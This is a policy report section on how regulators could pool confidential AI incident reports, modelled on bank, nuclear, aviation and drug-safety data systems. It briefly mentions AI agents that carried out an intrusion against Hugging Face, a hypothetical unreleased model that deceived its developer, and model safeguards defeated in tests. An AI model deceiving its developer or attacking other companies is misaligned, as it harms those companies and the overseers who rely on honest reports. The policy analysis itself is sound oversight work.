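| Dates of the incident and its discovery | Shows how long incidents go unnoticed |
| Kind of incident, from a fixed list | Allows comparison between years and states |
| Training, testing, internal use or customer use | Shows where incidents happen |
| Whether safeguards were on, and what failed | Helps others prevent a repeat |
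| Who discovered it: the developer, an employee or an outsider | Gives a clue to how many incidents developers miss |
| An incident number that the states share | Prevents double counting |

The first three fields are unlikely to identify anyone, though the hours of activity could if one developer accounts for most of them. The other fields could expose a developer when incidents are rare, so an office might publish them only after several years or for incidents that are already public.

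New York's office could collect most of this information by issuing rules. Cal OES has less freedom to add questions, but it could ask every large developer that sends it internal-use summaries to confirm voluntarily that it had no incidents, and publish how many confirmed this. Cal OES could also publish the definition and the number of unreviewed reports without collecting anything new.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices, including how it triages incident information, to shape its management of AI risks for years. The categories in the January 2027 report will probably become the baseline for later reports, even if the first count of incidents is zero.

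## How other fields pool confidential national data

A count of four AI incidents in California would be more useful if an official could compare it with records from the EU and South Korea. Governments already combine confidential records in other fields. Bank supervisors pool data on the world's largest banks, nuclear regulators exchange reports on faults at power plants, and aviation and medicines authorities send records to international databases.

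### The data hub for the largest banks

In the mid-2000s, large banks liked a trade that seemed risk-free. They bought highly rated securities, insured them against default, and kept the small difference between the yield and the premium. Examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed the trade at about the same time. They compared their findings in a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. Hsu (2023) recalls in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* that the totals were "eye-opening".

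In the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors in different countries had the same problem on a larger scale. Each knew how much its own banks stood to lose if Lehman Brothers or the insurer AIG failed, but nobody knew the total. The supervisors began sharing lists of each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, other financial firms and ordinary companies.

The G20 governments wanted a more permanent arrangement. In November 2009 they asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, to improve the collection and sharing of such data, according to the FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011). That request led to the International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks.

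The hub holds two main kinds of data. One covers a bank's dealings with named counterparties, such as how much Bank X has lent to Bank Y. The other covers a bank's exposure to a whole country, sector or market, such as its loans to Russian companies. Banks report the data on a common form to their home supervisor, who passes it on to Basel.

The FSB planned to collect the data in three phases, and each started late.

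| Data | Planned start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|
| Largest credit exposures | End of 2012 | March 2013 |
| Main sources of funding | End of 2013 | 2014–15 |
| Detailed balance sheets | End of 2014 | Second half of 2017 at the earliest; under way in all relevant countries by the end of 2021 |

The IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022) is the source for the last date. Even the first phase took 40 months from the G20's request, although supervisors' lists of 20 were already a working prototype.

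### The agreement among supervisors

A memorandum of understanding, the Multilateral Framework, governs the hub. Before joining, supervisors examined one another's confidentiality rules, as described by Tissot and Bese Goksu, in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. Oung (2013), in *Overview of data on G-SIFIs*, lists other controls:

- Access depends on reciprocity, so supervisors who want data must also supply them.
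- Recipients may use the data only for agreed purposes.
- The hub sends out standard reports. A supervisor who wants the raw data must ask for them and get prior consent.
- Each country has one vote in the group that governs the hub, and decisions must be unanimous.

GFMA, a trade association for financial firms, and another industry group asked the FSB to clarify who could use the data and how authorities would keep them confidential. The data also name companies that never agreed to take part, because a bank's borrowers include firms that no participating authority supervises. AI incident files would have the same problem. For example, a report on OpenAI's July intrusion would contain details of Hugging Face's security.

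According to FSB (2013), only the participating supervisors received reports at first. The supervisors later widened access slightly. The BIS says that designated staff at supervisors in the banks' home countries now receive confidential reports. If all the authorities approve, selected international institutions also receive special reports "from time to time", containing only aggregate data. Hsu names the BIS, the IMF and the FSB as the recipients of aggregated reports.

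The IMF does not receive figures for named banks, although it has a formal mandate to monitor financial stability and long experience with governments' secrets. In July 2017, almost eight years after the G20's request, Tissot and Bese Goksu wrote that supervisors and the international institutions were still settling the practical details of even the aggregate reports. If the UN panel wanted to read a named developer's test results, it would be asking for more than the IMF receives.

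The hub also appears to offer nothing to a country that only hosts foreign banks. Most governments are in that position with AI, because they have no leading developer of their own and their citizens use foreign models.

By October 2023, 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions were reporting to the hub. They included 25 banks from the FSB's list of those whose failure would threaten the global financial system, more than 80% of that list. *International Sharing of Granular Data on Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (Tissot, Piazza and Bese Goksu, 2017) reports that China did not take part in 2017 although it had such banks, while Canada took part without having any. An incomplete pool can still be valuable. Hsu says that when fears of a Greek default spread in 2011, the supervisors' earlier report was the only way for authorities to see banks' combined exposures.

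Some officials doubt that all this secrecy is necessary. Ruth Judson of the US Federal Reserve spoke at the same workshop as Tissot and colleagues about a 2013 proposal to make American banks publish 24 figures instead of 9 on their exposure to certain countries. Few people commented on the proposal, and nobody objected strongly. Judson concluded that public disclosure is often easier than regulators expect.

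Statistics Canada told the workshop about a similar discovery. The cell-size and dominance rules it had applied for decades came from a 1970s memo, not from the country's statistics law. Under a new approach, the office can publish a figure if several firms could have contributed to it, since readers cannot tell which one did. Of the 171 figures in its 2015 table of Canadian investment abroad, the number left blank fell from 77 to 23. Cal OES could consider the same approach for its yearly report, though it would protect developers less well when an incident is already in the news.

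### The nuclear reporting system

Nuclear regulators use the International Reporting System for Operating Experience to tell one another about events at power plants, including those that hurt nobody. For example, an emergency diesel generator might fail to start during a test. The plant has a spare, but dozens of other plants may use the same part. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) began the system as a trial in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NEA now runs it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body.

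The founding rules are in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* Incident Reporting System. Under these rules, the generator's failure would become an international report in roughly five steps:

1. The operator tells its national regulator, as its own country's law requires.
2. A national coordinator checks the event against common criteria, which include failures of emergency generators, small faults that keep recurring, and near misses.
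3. The coordinator sends the NEA a short description within a month, and normally a detailed report within three months. The detailed report names the plant and covers 12 subjects, including how staff detected the fault, its possible causes and the lessons.
4. The NEA forwards the report to all participants within three working days.
5. Any participant can ask for more information through the NEA, and everyone receives the answer.

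The recommendation is not binding, and countries share information "in accordance with their own rules". The two agencies have since issued new guidance (the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines*, 2022), so today's deadlines may differ.

The founding rules set two levels of secrecy. Most reports are "restricted", which lets each national authority decide who else in its country may read them for official purposes. A country can instead mark a report "confidential", so that it goes only to people and organisations on a fixed list, who need that country's permission to pass it on. The IAEA says the database is now open to plant operators and technical support organisations as well as regulators. An engineer can therefore learn from a fault at another company's plant abroad. AI developers have no comparable way to read about each other's incidents.

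The OECD's rules also allowed a country without a nuclear plant to join as an observer and receive the reports, as long as it promised to start reporting if it ever had a reactor. A similar rule for AI would let the governments of countries without a leading developer read reports on the models their citizens use.

### How many nuclear reports there are, and what the public gets

Thirty-five countries contribute to the system. They sent 258 reports for 2012–2014, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2018), and 246 for 2015–2017. The NEA counted 454 working reactors worldwide at the end of 2018, so the 2015–2017 total works out to about one report per reactor every five and a half years.

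The public can read a digest of each period. For the 2015–2017 digest, consultants met in Vienna for a week in July 2018, reviewed all 246 reports and sorted the events into three categories (NEA, 2020). PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system* lists the categories as human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. The digest explains the lessons but does not reproduce the reports.

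Research based on the reports can also become public. Vital (2020) analysed 293 events from 2010 to 2019 that were relevant to Brazil's type of reactor. Such work is possible because the coordinators code each event using nine standard groups of codes. A researcher can count failures with a given cause without reading hundreds of descriptions in different styles.

The digest's main weakness is its publication delay. The 2015–2017 edition came out in 2020. This does little harm in nuclear power, where a plant may run for 40 years with the same type of pump. But a digest of AI incidents from 2026 that came out in 2029 would describe models that developers had replaced several times. Its lessons about sandboxes and monitoring might still apply, but the UN panel has to report every year.

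### Aviation accidents and side effects of medicines

Aviation authorities keep much less information secret. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes normally investigates. It sends a preliminary report within 30 days to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. After the investigation, it sends a standard data report, which ICAO adds to a database covering its 193 member states.

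The country should also publish its final report, if possible within a year. But it keeps cockpit voice recordings and witness statements confidential unless an authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations. The public learns what happened and why, and pilots can speak to investigators without expecting their interviews to be published.

In the EU, national authorities also pool reports of less serious events, such as two aircraft coming too close. Universities that study aviation safety can apply for information from this collection, and officials decide case by case what to release.

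Medicines regulators began pooling reports of side effects after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The World Health Organization started its monitoring programme in 1968, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages the database, VigiBase. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to a national centre, which removes patients' names and sends the reports to Uppsala in a standard format. More than 150 countries take part, and VigiBase holds over 35 million reports.

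Access to VigiBase depends on the user. National centres can search one another's reports. Outside researchers can apply for data on individual cases, normally without the doctor's written account, and must explain the data's limits when they publish. Anyone can use a public website to see how many reports a medicine has, by type of reaction, age group, sex and continent. Regulators could copy this arrangement for AI fairly easily once they had enough reports.

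### Whether confidentiality makes reports franker

Officials often defend secrecy by arguing that people report more, and more honestly, when outsiders cannot use what they report against them. Critics reply that nobody can tell what is missing from a secret file. Both arguments have some support in these fields.

The best evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting comes from American pilots. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited them to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. But it could also suspend their licences, and many pilots did not trust it. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976 and has since received around two million. It removes the names and publishes many of the accounts. Pilots who report a mistake can also avoid some penalties, so confidentiality is not the only reason they report.

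NASA's system protects the reporter's identity but makes most of the account public. This works because a report could have come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots. If a published account described an unreleased AI model that had deceived its developer, readers could narrow the developer down to a few companies.

The bank hub is weaker evidence that confidentiality encourages candor, because banks must report their figures by law and their supervisors can inspect the books. Confidentiality mainly persuaded supervisors to share the figures with each other. The same may be true of AI. The EU's AI Office can already fine a developer for a misleading answer, but a foreign regulator would not send the Office a file without a promise of confidentiality.

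Evidence from nuclear regulation is mixed on whether secrecy helps. Regulators' restricted reports name the plant and discuss causes, which suggests that it does. But American operators must also file reports on significant events, and the US regulator publishes hundreds of these a year, including their explanations of causes and corrective action. Strict rules about what a report must contain, and inspectors who can check it, may matter more than whether the report is confidential.

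Keeping reports confidential does not guarantee that people will submit them. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Doctors had little to fear from reporting, but many were probably too busy or unsure that the medicine had caused the side effect. AI developers could fail to report for equally ordinary reasons, as when OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May but its leaders did not understand them.

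The nuclear figures are also hard to interpret. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, an extract from a textbook, notes that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to their number of plants, and attributes this to problems of local organisation. Vital explains that each coordinator chooses the most relevant events. The public total therefore doesn't show whether one report per reactor every five and a half years reflects sensible selection, lazy coordinators or a reluctance to embarrass a national industry.

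Outsiders can detect missing reports much more easily in aviation, because airliner crashes are public knowledge. In 2023, for example, the airline association IATA complained that governments had published proper final reports on fewer than half of the accidents of the previous five years.

Confidentiality generally seems to improve explanations of incidents more than counts of them. People say more about causes and near misses when they expect only specialists to read their reports, but they may still not report every event. A pool can reduce underreporting by comparing sources. When one bank lists a loan to another, supervisors can check whether the second bank lists the debt. An AI regulator could compare a developer's report with one from a company that the developer's AI agents attacked. The OECD's nuclear rules let its Nuclear Energy Agency ask a country about an incident the agency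 heard of elsewhere, and the body running an AI pool should have the same power.

Experience with AI so far gives no reason to rely on secrecy alone. California's confidential system may have received no incident reports, though that would be mostly because it defines incidents narrowly. The most detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion was public.

### Conditions for pooling, and whether AI meets them

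Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and the collapse of Lehman Brothers each persuaded governments that their own records were not enough. The IMF and FSB call political support "vital" to the success of their data programme. AI has had dozens of incidents in 2026 but no disaster on that scale. Governments have responded with inquiries, lawsuits and a planned US–Chinese channel for incidents, but not a common reporting system. They could pool data without waiting for a disaster, but officials who want this will find it harder to get their leaders' attention.

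**Common definitions.** Banks fill in the same form everywhere, and nuclear coordinators use the same criteria and codes. AI regulators do not agree on what an incident is. The three US states share a definition and could combine their files, but the combined files would still lack most serious events. Common definitions would be the easiest of the conditions to meet, because regulators could keep their own legal definitions and agree on a few shared fields for every report.

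**Similar regulators.** Every country in the bank hub has a supervisor that can demand data from its banks, and countries with nuclear plants have a regulator that inspects the plants. A US federal agency would naturally supervise most leading AI developers, but federal reporting is voluntary. California's office receives reports but has little power to question them. The British institute tests models but is not a regulator, and China's internet regulator concentrates on political content. The EU's AI Office and South Korea's science ministry are the closest equivalents to a bank supervisor.

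**Reciprocity.** Bank supervisors share confidential data on their banks because they get other supervisors' data in return. In AI, the United States and China have most of the leading developers and would give far more than they received. Other governments could offer reports of harm in their own countries, which developers may not know about. They could also offer files on American models, since the EU and South Korea regulate foreign developers that serve their markets. The bank hub gets its data on each bank from the bank's home country, so without American supervisors it would lose many of the world's largest banks. An AI pool could still contain a good deal about American models without American officials taking part.

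**A trusted host.** The BIS had collected banking statistics from central banks for decades before it opened the hub, and in 2017 authorities in 31 countries supplied one of its main series. Some of the staff who set up the hub had worked on the supervisors' earlier report. No organisation has a similar record with AI developers' secrets. The OECD runs a public database of AI incidents drawn from news stories, the network of AI institutes has no statute, and the UN panel has not yet shown how it would keep files secret. The nuclear example suggests that two organisations could share the job, one trusted by rich countries and the other open to nearly everyone.

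International institutions can use the hub's aggregate reports because they combine data from about 30 banks, enough to conceal any one bank's data. The AI laws cover too few developers for this, and an average of their test results would mean little if they had run different tests. The nuclear system is therefore a better model for AI. Its reports describe what failed and how to prevent a repeat, which remains useful after an editor removes the company's name.

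The bank hub began with one type of data and a few supervisors, and the nuclear system ran as a trial before the OECD formally recommended it. Both later expanded, but the IMF and FSB report that authorities postponed a plan to cover large insurers after insurance supervisors changed their approach to risk. Meetings also helped to build trust. At the nuclear coordinators' meeting in October 2022, companies could join the discussion of recent events, but only the coordinators and their deputies could attend the part on analysis (IAEA 2022). Hsu thinks the conversations needed to produce the bank reports are more valuable than the reports themselves.

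For AI, the EU and South Korea would be the most promising pair to start with. Their regulators can investigate American developers, and the EU's Code and South Korea's draft notice both call for reports on the causes of incidents. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act permits an exchange with a foreign regulator under a confidentiality arrangement, though Korean officials would have to find a basis in their own law. The two sides could begin by exchanging root-cause reports on the same few kinds of incident. If this took as long as the first phase of the bank hub, they would share the first files in April 2030 after a decision in December 2026.

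## What an international assessor would need in order to receive confidential files

An exchange of confidential files between the EU and South Korea would still exclude international assessors, since they are not regulators. If legislators gave them access, the assessors would need rules on who may read a file and how to use it in a public report.

### The UN panel's secrecy rules

The panel's legal protection for secrets is quite strong. Its members have the status of UN "experts on mission", which the UN also gives to human rights investigators. UN regulations forbid these experts to disclose non-public information they learn through their position, unless their duties require it or the Secretary-General authorises it. This obligation continues after they leave. The UN Secretariat can also classify documents it receives in confidence.

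The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the experts' papers and all documents the UN holds inviolable. If an injured customer sued a developer in California, the UN could refuse to give the court its copy of the developer's file.

But the convention also makes leaks harder to punish. Experts are immune from legal process for what they say and write on their mission. In 1999 the International Court of Justice applied this immunity to a UN investigator whom companies in Malaysia had sued over a magazine interview. A panel member who leaked a pathogen study would probably be acting outside the mission, but courts give great weight to the Secretary-General's view on whether an act was part of it. Regulators who normally threaten leakers with prosecution may find this hard to accept.

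Another difficulty is the number of people who help with drafts. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists nine rapporteurs from five UN bodies and three drafting staff from the United Nations University, besides the 40 members. The panel's *FAQ* says that this secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. That protects the panel's independence, but access to a confidential file would have to be limited to far fewer people.

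The panel writes its own rules, so its leaders could set up a small reading group themselves. The EU's scientific panel would need its secretariat's agreement to do the same under the European Union's *Rules of procedure* (2025).

It is less clear whether a regulator's file counts as the "existing research" that the UN panel must synthesise. An unpublished test report is arguably research. The panel has already used evidence from outside academic journals. Its September brief on the Hugging Face intrusion drew on both companies' disclosures and an outside investigation. The UN General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, and could then add a procedure for confidential evidence.

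Conflicts of interest need attention sooner. Panel members must disclose them throughout their terms, but *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel's July report contained no individual declarations. The report named the panel's donors but not how much they gave or on what conditions. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, after Ahmed had investigated the panel's links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

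The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while a committee of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews declarations confidentially. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. For confidential files, recusal matters most, because a developer would want to know that no competitor's employee could read its tests.

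### Secrecy and citation in the *International AI Safety Report*

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the secretariat's files at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The act has an absolute exemption for information from another party if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. A separate exemption protects confidential information from other states and international organisations, unless the public interest favours release. That exemption also covers information from territories outside the UK, which should include California.

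Mila, the institute's partner in Quebec, is a private non-profit, so the province's access law probably does not cover it. But the law covers public bodies and universities, including some where Mila's researchers work. The secretariat would do best to keep any confidential file in London and not send copies to the report's writers abroad.

The bigger problem is how to use the file, because the report supports its claims with references that readers can look up. An early edition listed a clear description of methods and limitations among the signs of a good source, and readers cannot judge that description in a document they cannot see. Reviewers at competing developers also read drafts, so describing one company's confidential test could reveal it to rivals before publication.

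### Public conclusions from files that readers cannot check

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how assessors who read different evidence can reach different conclusions. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which relies on publicly available studies, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Later that year the EU's food safety authority, which had also read unpublished company studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies also asked somewhat different questions, so secrecy was not the only reason they disagreed. But without full access to the unpublished studies, outside scientists could not check all the evidence behind the EU authority's conclusion. In 2019 an EU court overturned the authority's refusals to release parts of the studies.

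The UN panel could face the same problem if it concluded from a confidential study that AI gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. A government that disliked the conclusion could dismiss it as unverifiable, and a scientist who suspected a mistake could not check the study.

Confidential evidence can still be scientifically credible if someone independent checks it. In the 1990s, critics of a Harvard study that linked air pollution to deaths demanded its data, which included private health records. Harvard gave an independent team access, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main findings. In an AI assessment, one group of experts could draw a conclusion from a confidential file, and a second group could check the conclusion against the file.

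Under the climate panel's rules, personal communications of scientific results are not acceptable sources, and reviewers can ask to see unpublished material that authors cite. Tucker and colleagues would go further and publish the evidence submitted to the UN's AI panel, which would rule out confidential files. A reasonable compromise would be a public log of confidential files that gives the type of document, the authority that holds it, the date, who read it, and whether anyone removed material from the assessor's text. Assessors should also mark each claim that rests on a confidential file, and avoid basing a main conclusion on one such file alone.

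### Four ways to use a closed file

An assessor does not always need a copy of the file. The table gives four options and the legal steps they would probably need.

| Method | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator answers set questions | No new law if the answers reveal nothing confidential; the AI Office decides | Cal OES could include answers about incidents in its yearly report; the Legislature should authorise answers from internal-use summaries |
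| Approved experts read files on site | Parliament and the Council add international scientific bodies to Article 78(5); the Commission then makes a confidentiality arrangement with the UN | The Legislature amends the sharing clause and the need-to-know rule; Cal OES then agrees terms with the UN |
| The regulator publishes a summary | No new law if the text omits confidential information; the AI Office writes it | The Legislature permits summaries of single incidents and of internal-use risks |
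| The developer consents | The developer signs a waiver, as does anyone else whose secrets are in the file | The developer signs the same waiver and sends its own copy; the Legislature may have to act before Cal OES can release the state's copy |

Set questions work best for claims about the whole industry. The UN panel could ask the AI Office, "In how many Model Reports did novices with the model complete at least twice as many steps of a biological task as novices with only the internet?" The office might answer that this happened in three of the nine reports that made the comparison. A company could not keep its result out of the count on the grounds that it was embarrassing.

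The answer would depend on officials reading nine differently designed studies consistently, so a second official should repeat the count. The office would also have to agree on the full list of questions in advance, because readers could combine answers to identify a single company's result. For example, if the office answered "three of nine" and later "two of the eight from companies with closed models", readers could work out the result of the only company with an open model.

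Reading the files on site would give assessors the most information, because experts could notice a flaw that nobody thought to ask about. For example, they might find that the volunteers in a pathogen study were biology graduates rather than novices. But they would need permission to publish that finding, perhaps after the regulator had checked it for secrets. Without permission, they would know about the flaw but be unable to report it, like a member of the EU's scientific panel who also advises the UN.

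California would face an additional legal question, since the US Constitution limits states' agreements with foreign powers. In 2020 a federal judge upheld California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. But an agreement to show the UN files on dangerous AI models might be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, particularly if federal security agencies opposed it.

Published summaries would be the easiest for readers to use. The Commission already publishes versions of its competition decisions without business secrets, after companies identify what they want removed. It could do the same for a Model Report or the final report on a serious incident. The EU's scientific panel could design a common format, since the European Commission (2025) listed work on "tools and templates" among the panel's tasks when recruiting members. The summary would need to give the test's method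 and the groups' scores as well as the developer's conclusion, or it would be no better than a system card.

Developer consent could be the quickest option. An assessor could check that the developer's copy matched the file the AI Office received by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character produces a different code. The AI Office would calculate the hash of its file, and the assessor would calculate the hash of the developer's copy. A redacted copy would not match, so the developer would need to submit its report in sections, each with its own hash.

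An obvious weakness of relying on consent is that companies with reassuring results are more likely to give it. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information already face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Developers could reduce the bias by consenting before they run the tests. For example, they could consent to the release of the biological-risk section for every model they launch in 2027. An assessor could then use set questions to learn whether companies that refused had noticeably worse results.

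### Proposals for sharing between governments

Arnold and Llerena make the most direct case for information exchange between the United States and the EU. They argue that the AI Office will receive information useful to American public safety and cybersecurity well before most US laws produce it. The Commission could share some of this information under Article 78(5), and the UK AI Security Institute could add its expertise. They accept that setting up the system would cost something but consider it a cheap way to improve security.

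The proposal needs a suitable American recipient. The federal centre that tests AI models does not regulate developers, so it may not qualify under Article 78(5). Its parent, the Commerce Department, is more likely to qualify because it enforces export controls. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 the department used its export control powers to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. If the department received a file, the arrangement could let the centre analyse it.

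Such an exchange would help international assessors only if the governments published something. Arnold and Llerena do want officials to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. They note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face intrusion. A joint US–EU report on the causes of several incidents would be more useful to the UN panel than an assurance that the two governments are talking.

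AI institutes have already published work of this kind, but based it on tests rather than regulators' files. The American and British institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 to cooperate on testing. That November they published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them test before release. In a September 2025 technology agreement, the two countries promised further work on measuring advanced models. None of this gives either institute a right to the other government's regulatory files.

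The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a good argument for wider sharing but has not turned it into a proposal. Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that a local failure could spread across borders. The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations, in keeping with the panel's mandate. In its July report, the panel called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. Governments could negotiate a sharing agreement there, but the platform would not itself give anyone access to files.

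### Objections to sharing

Developers can object that every new reader increases the risk of a leak, and that they would suffer most of the harm. A leak could show competitors how a company trains its models, or show plaintiffs which warnings its staff ignored. On-site reading and recusal rules would deal with much of the risk from competitors. The risk from plaintiffs is harder to reduce, because even an accurate published summary could help them. But protecting a company from embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting its inventions, and regulators should treat the two separately.

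Security officials have a stronger case for restricting access where a file describes how to defeat a model's safeguards or grow a pathogen. The UN panel includes citizens of the United States, China and Russia, and its founding resolution does not mention security checks. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Officials might therefore insist on choosing the readers by nationality, which would damage the panel's claim to represent science rather than governments.

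Using set questions largely avoids this dispute. An assessor can report that safeguards failed in four of six tests without knowing the prompts that defeated them. An international report probably shouldn't say more than that about the most dangerous details anyway.

States without access have a different complaint, that an exchange limited to the United States and its close allies would give more information to governments that already have the most. The UN panel's July report found that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Letting a few experts read the files on site would only partly solve the problem, since everyone else would have to trust the readers. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel when it was being negotiated, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The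 same dispute could recur over who chooses the readers.

Regulators could partly address this complaint by publishing their answers to the panel's questions, so that every government received them at the same time. The panel could also invite governments without AI regulators to propose questions. For example, Kenya's health ministry might ask whether developers had tested their safeguards in Swahili, and the AI Office could answer without revealing trade secrets.
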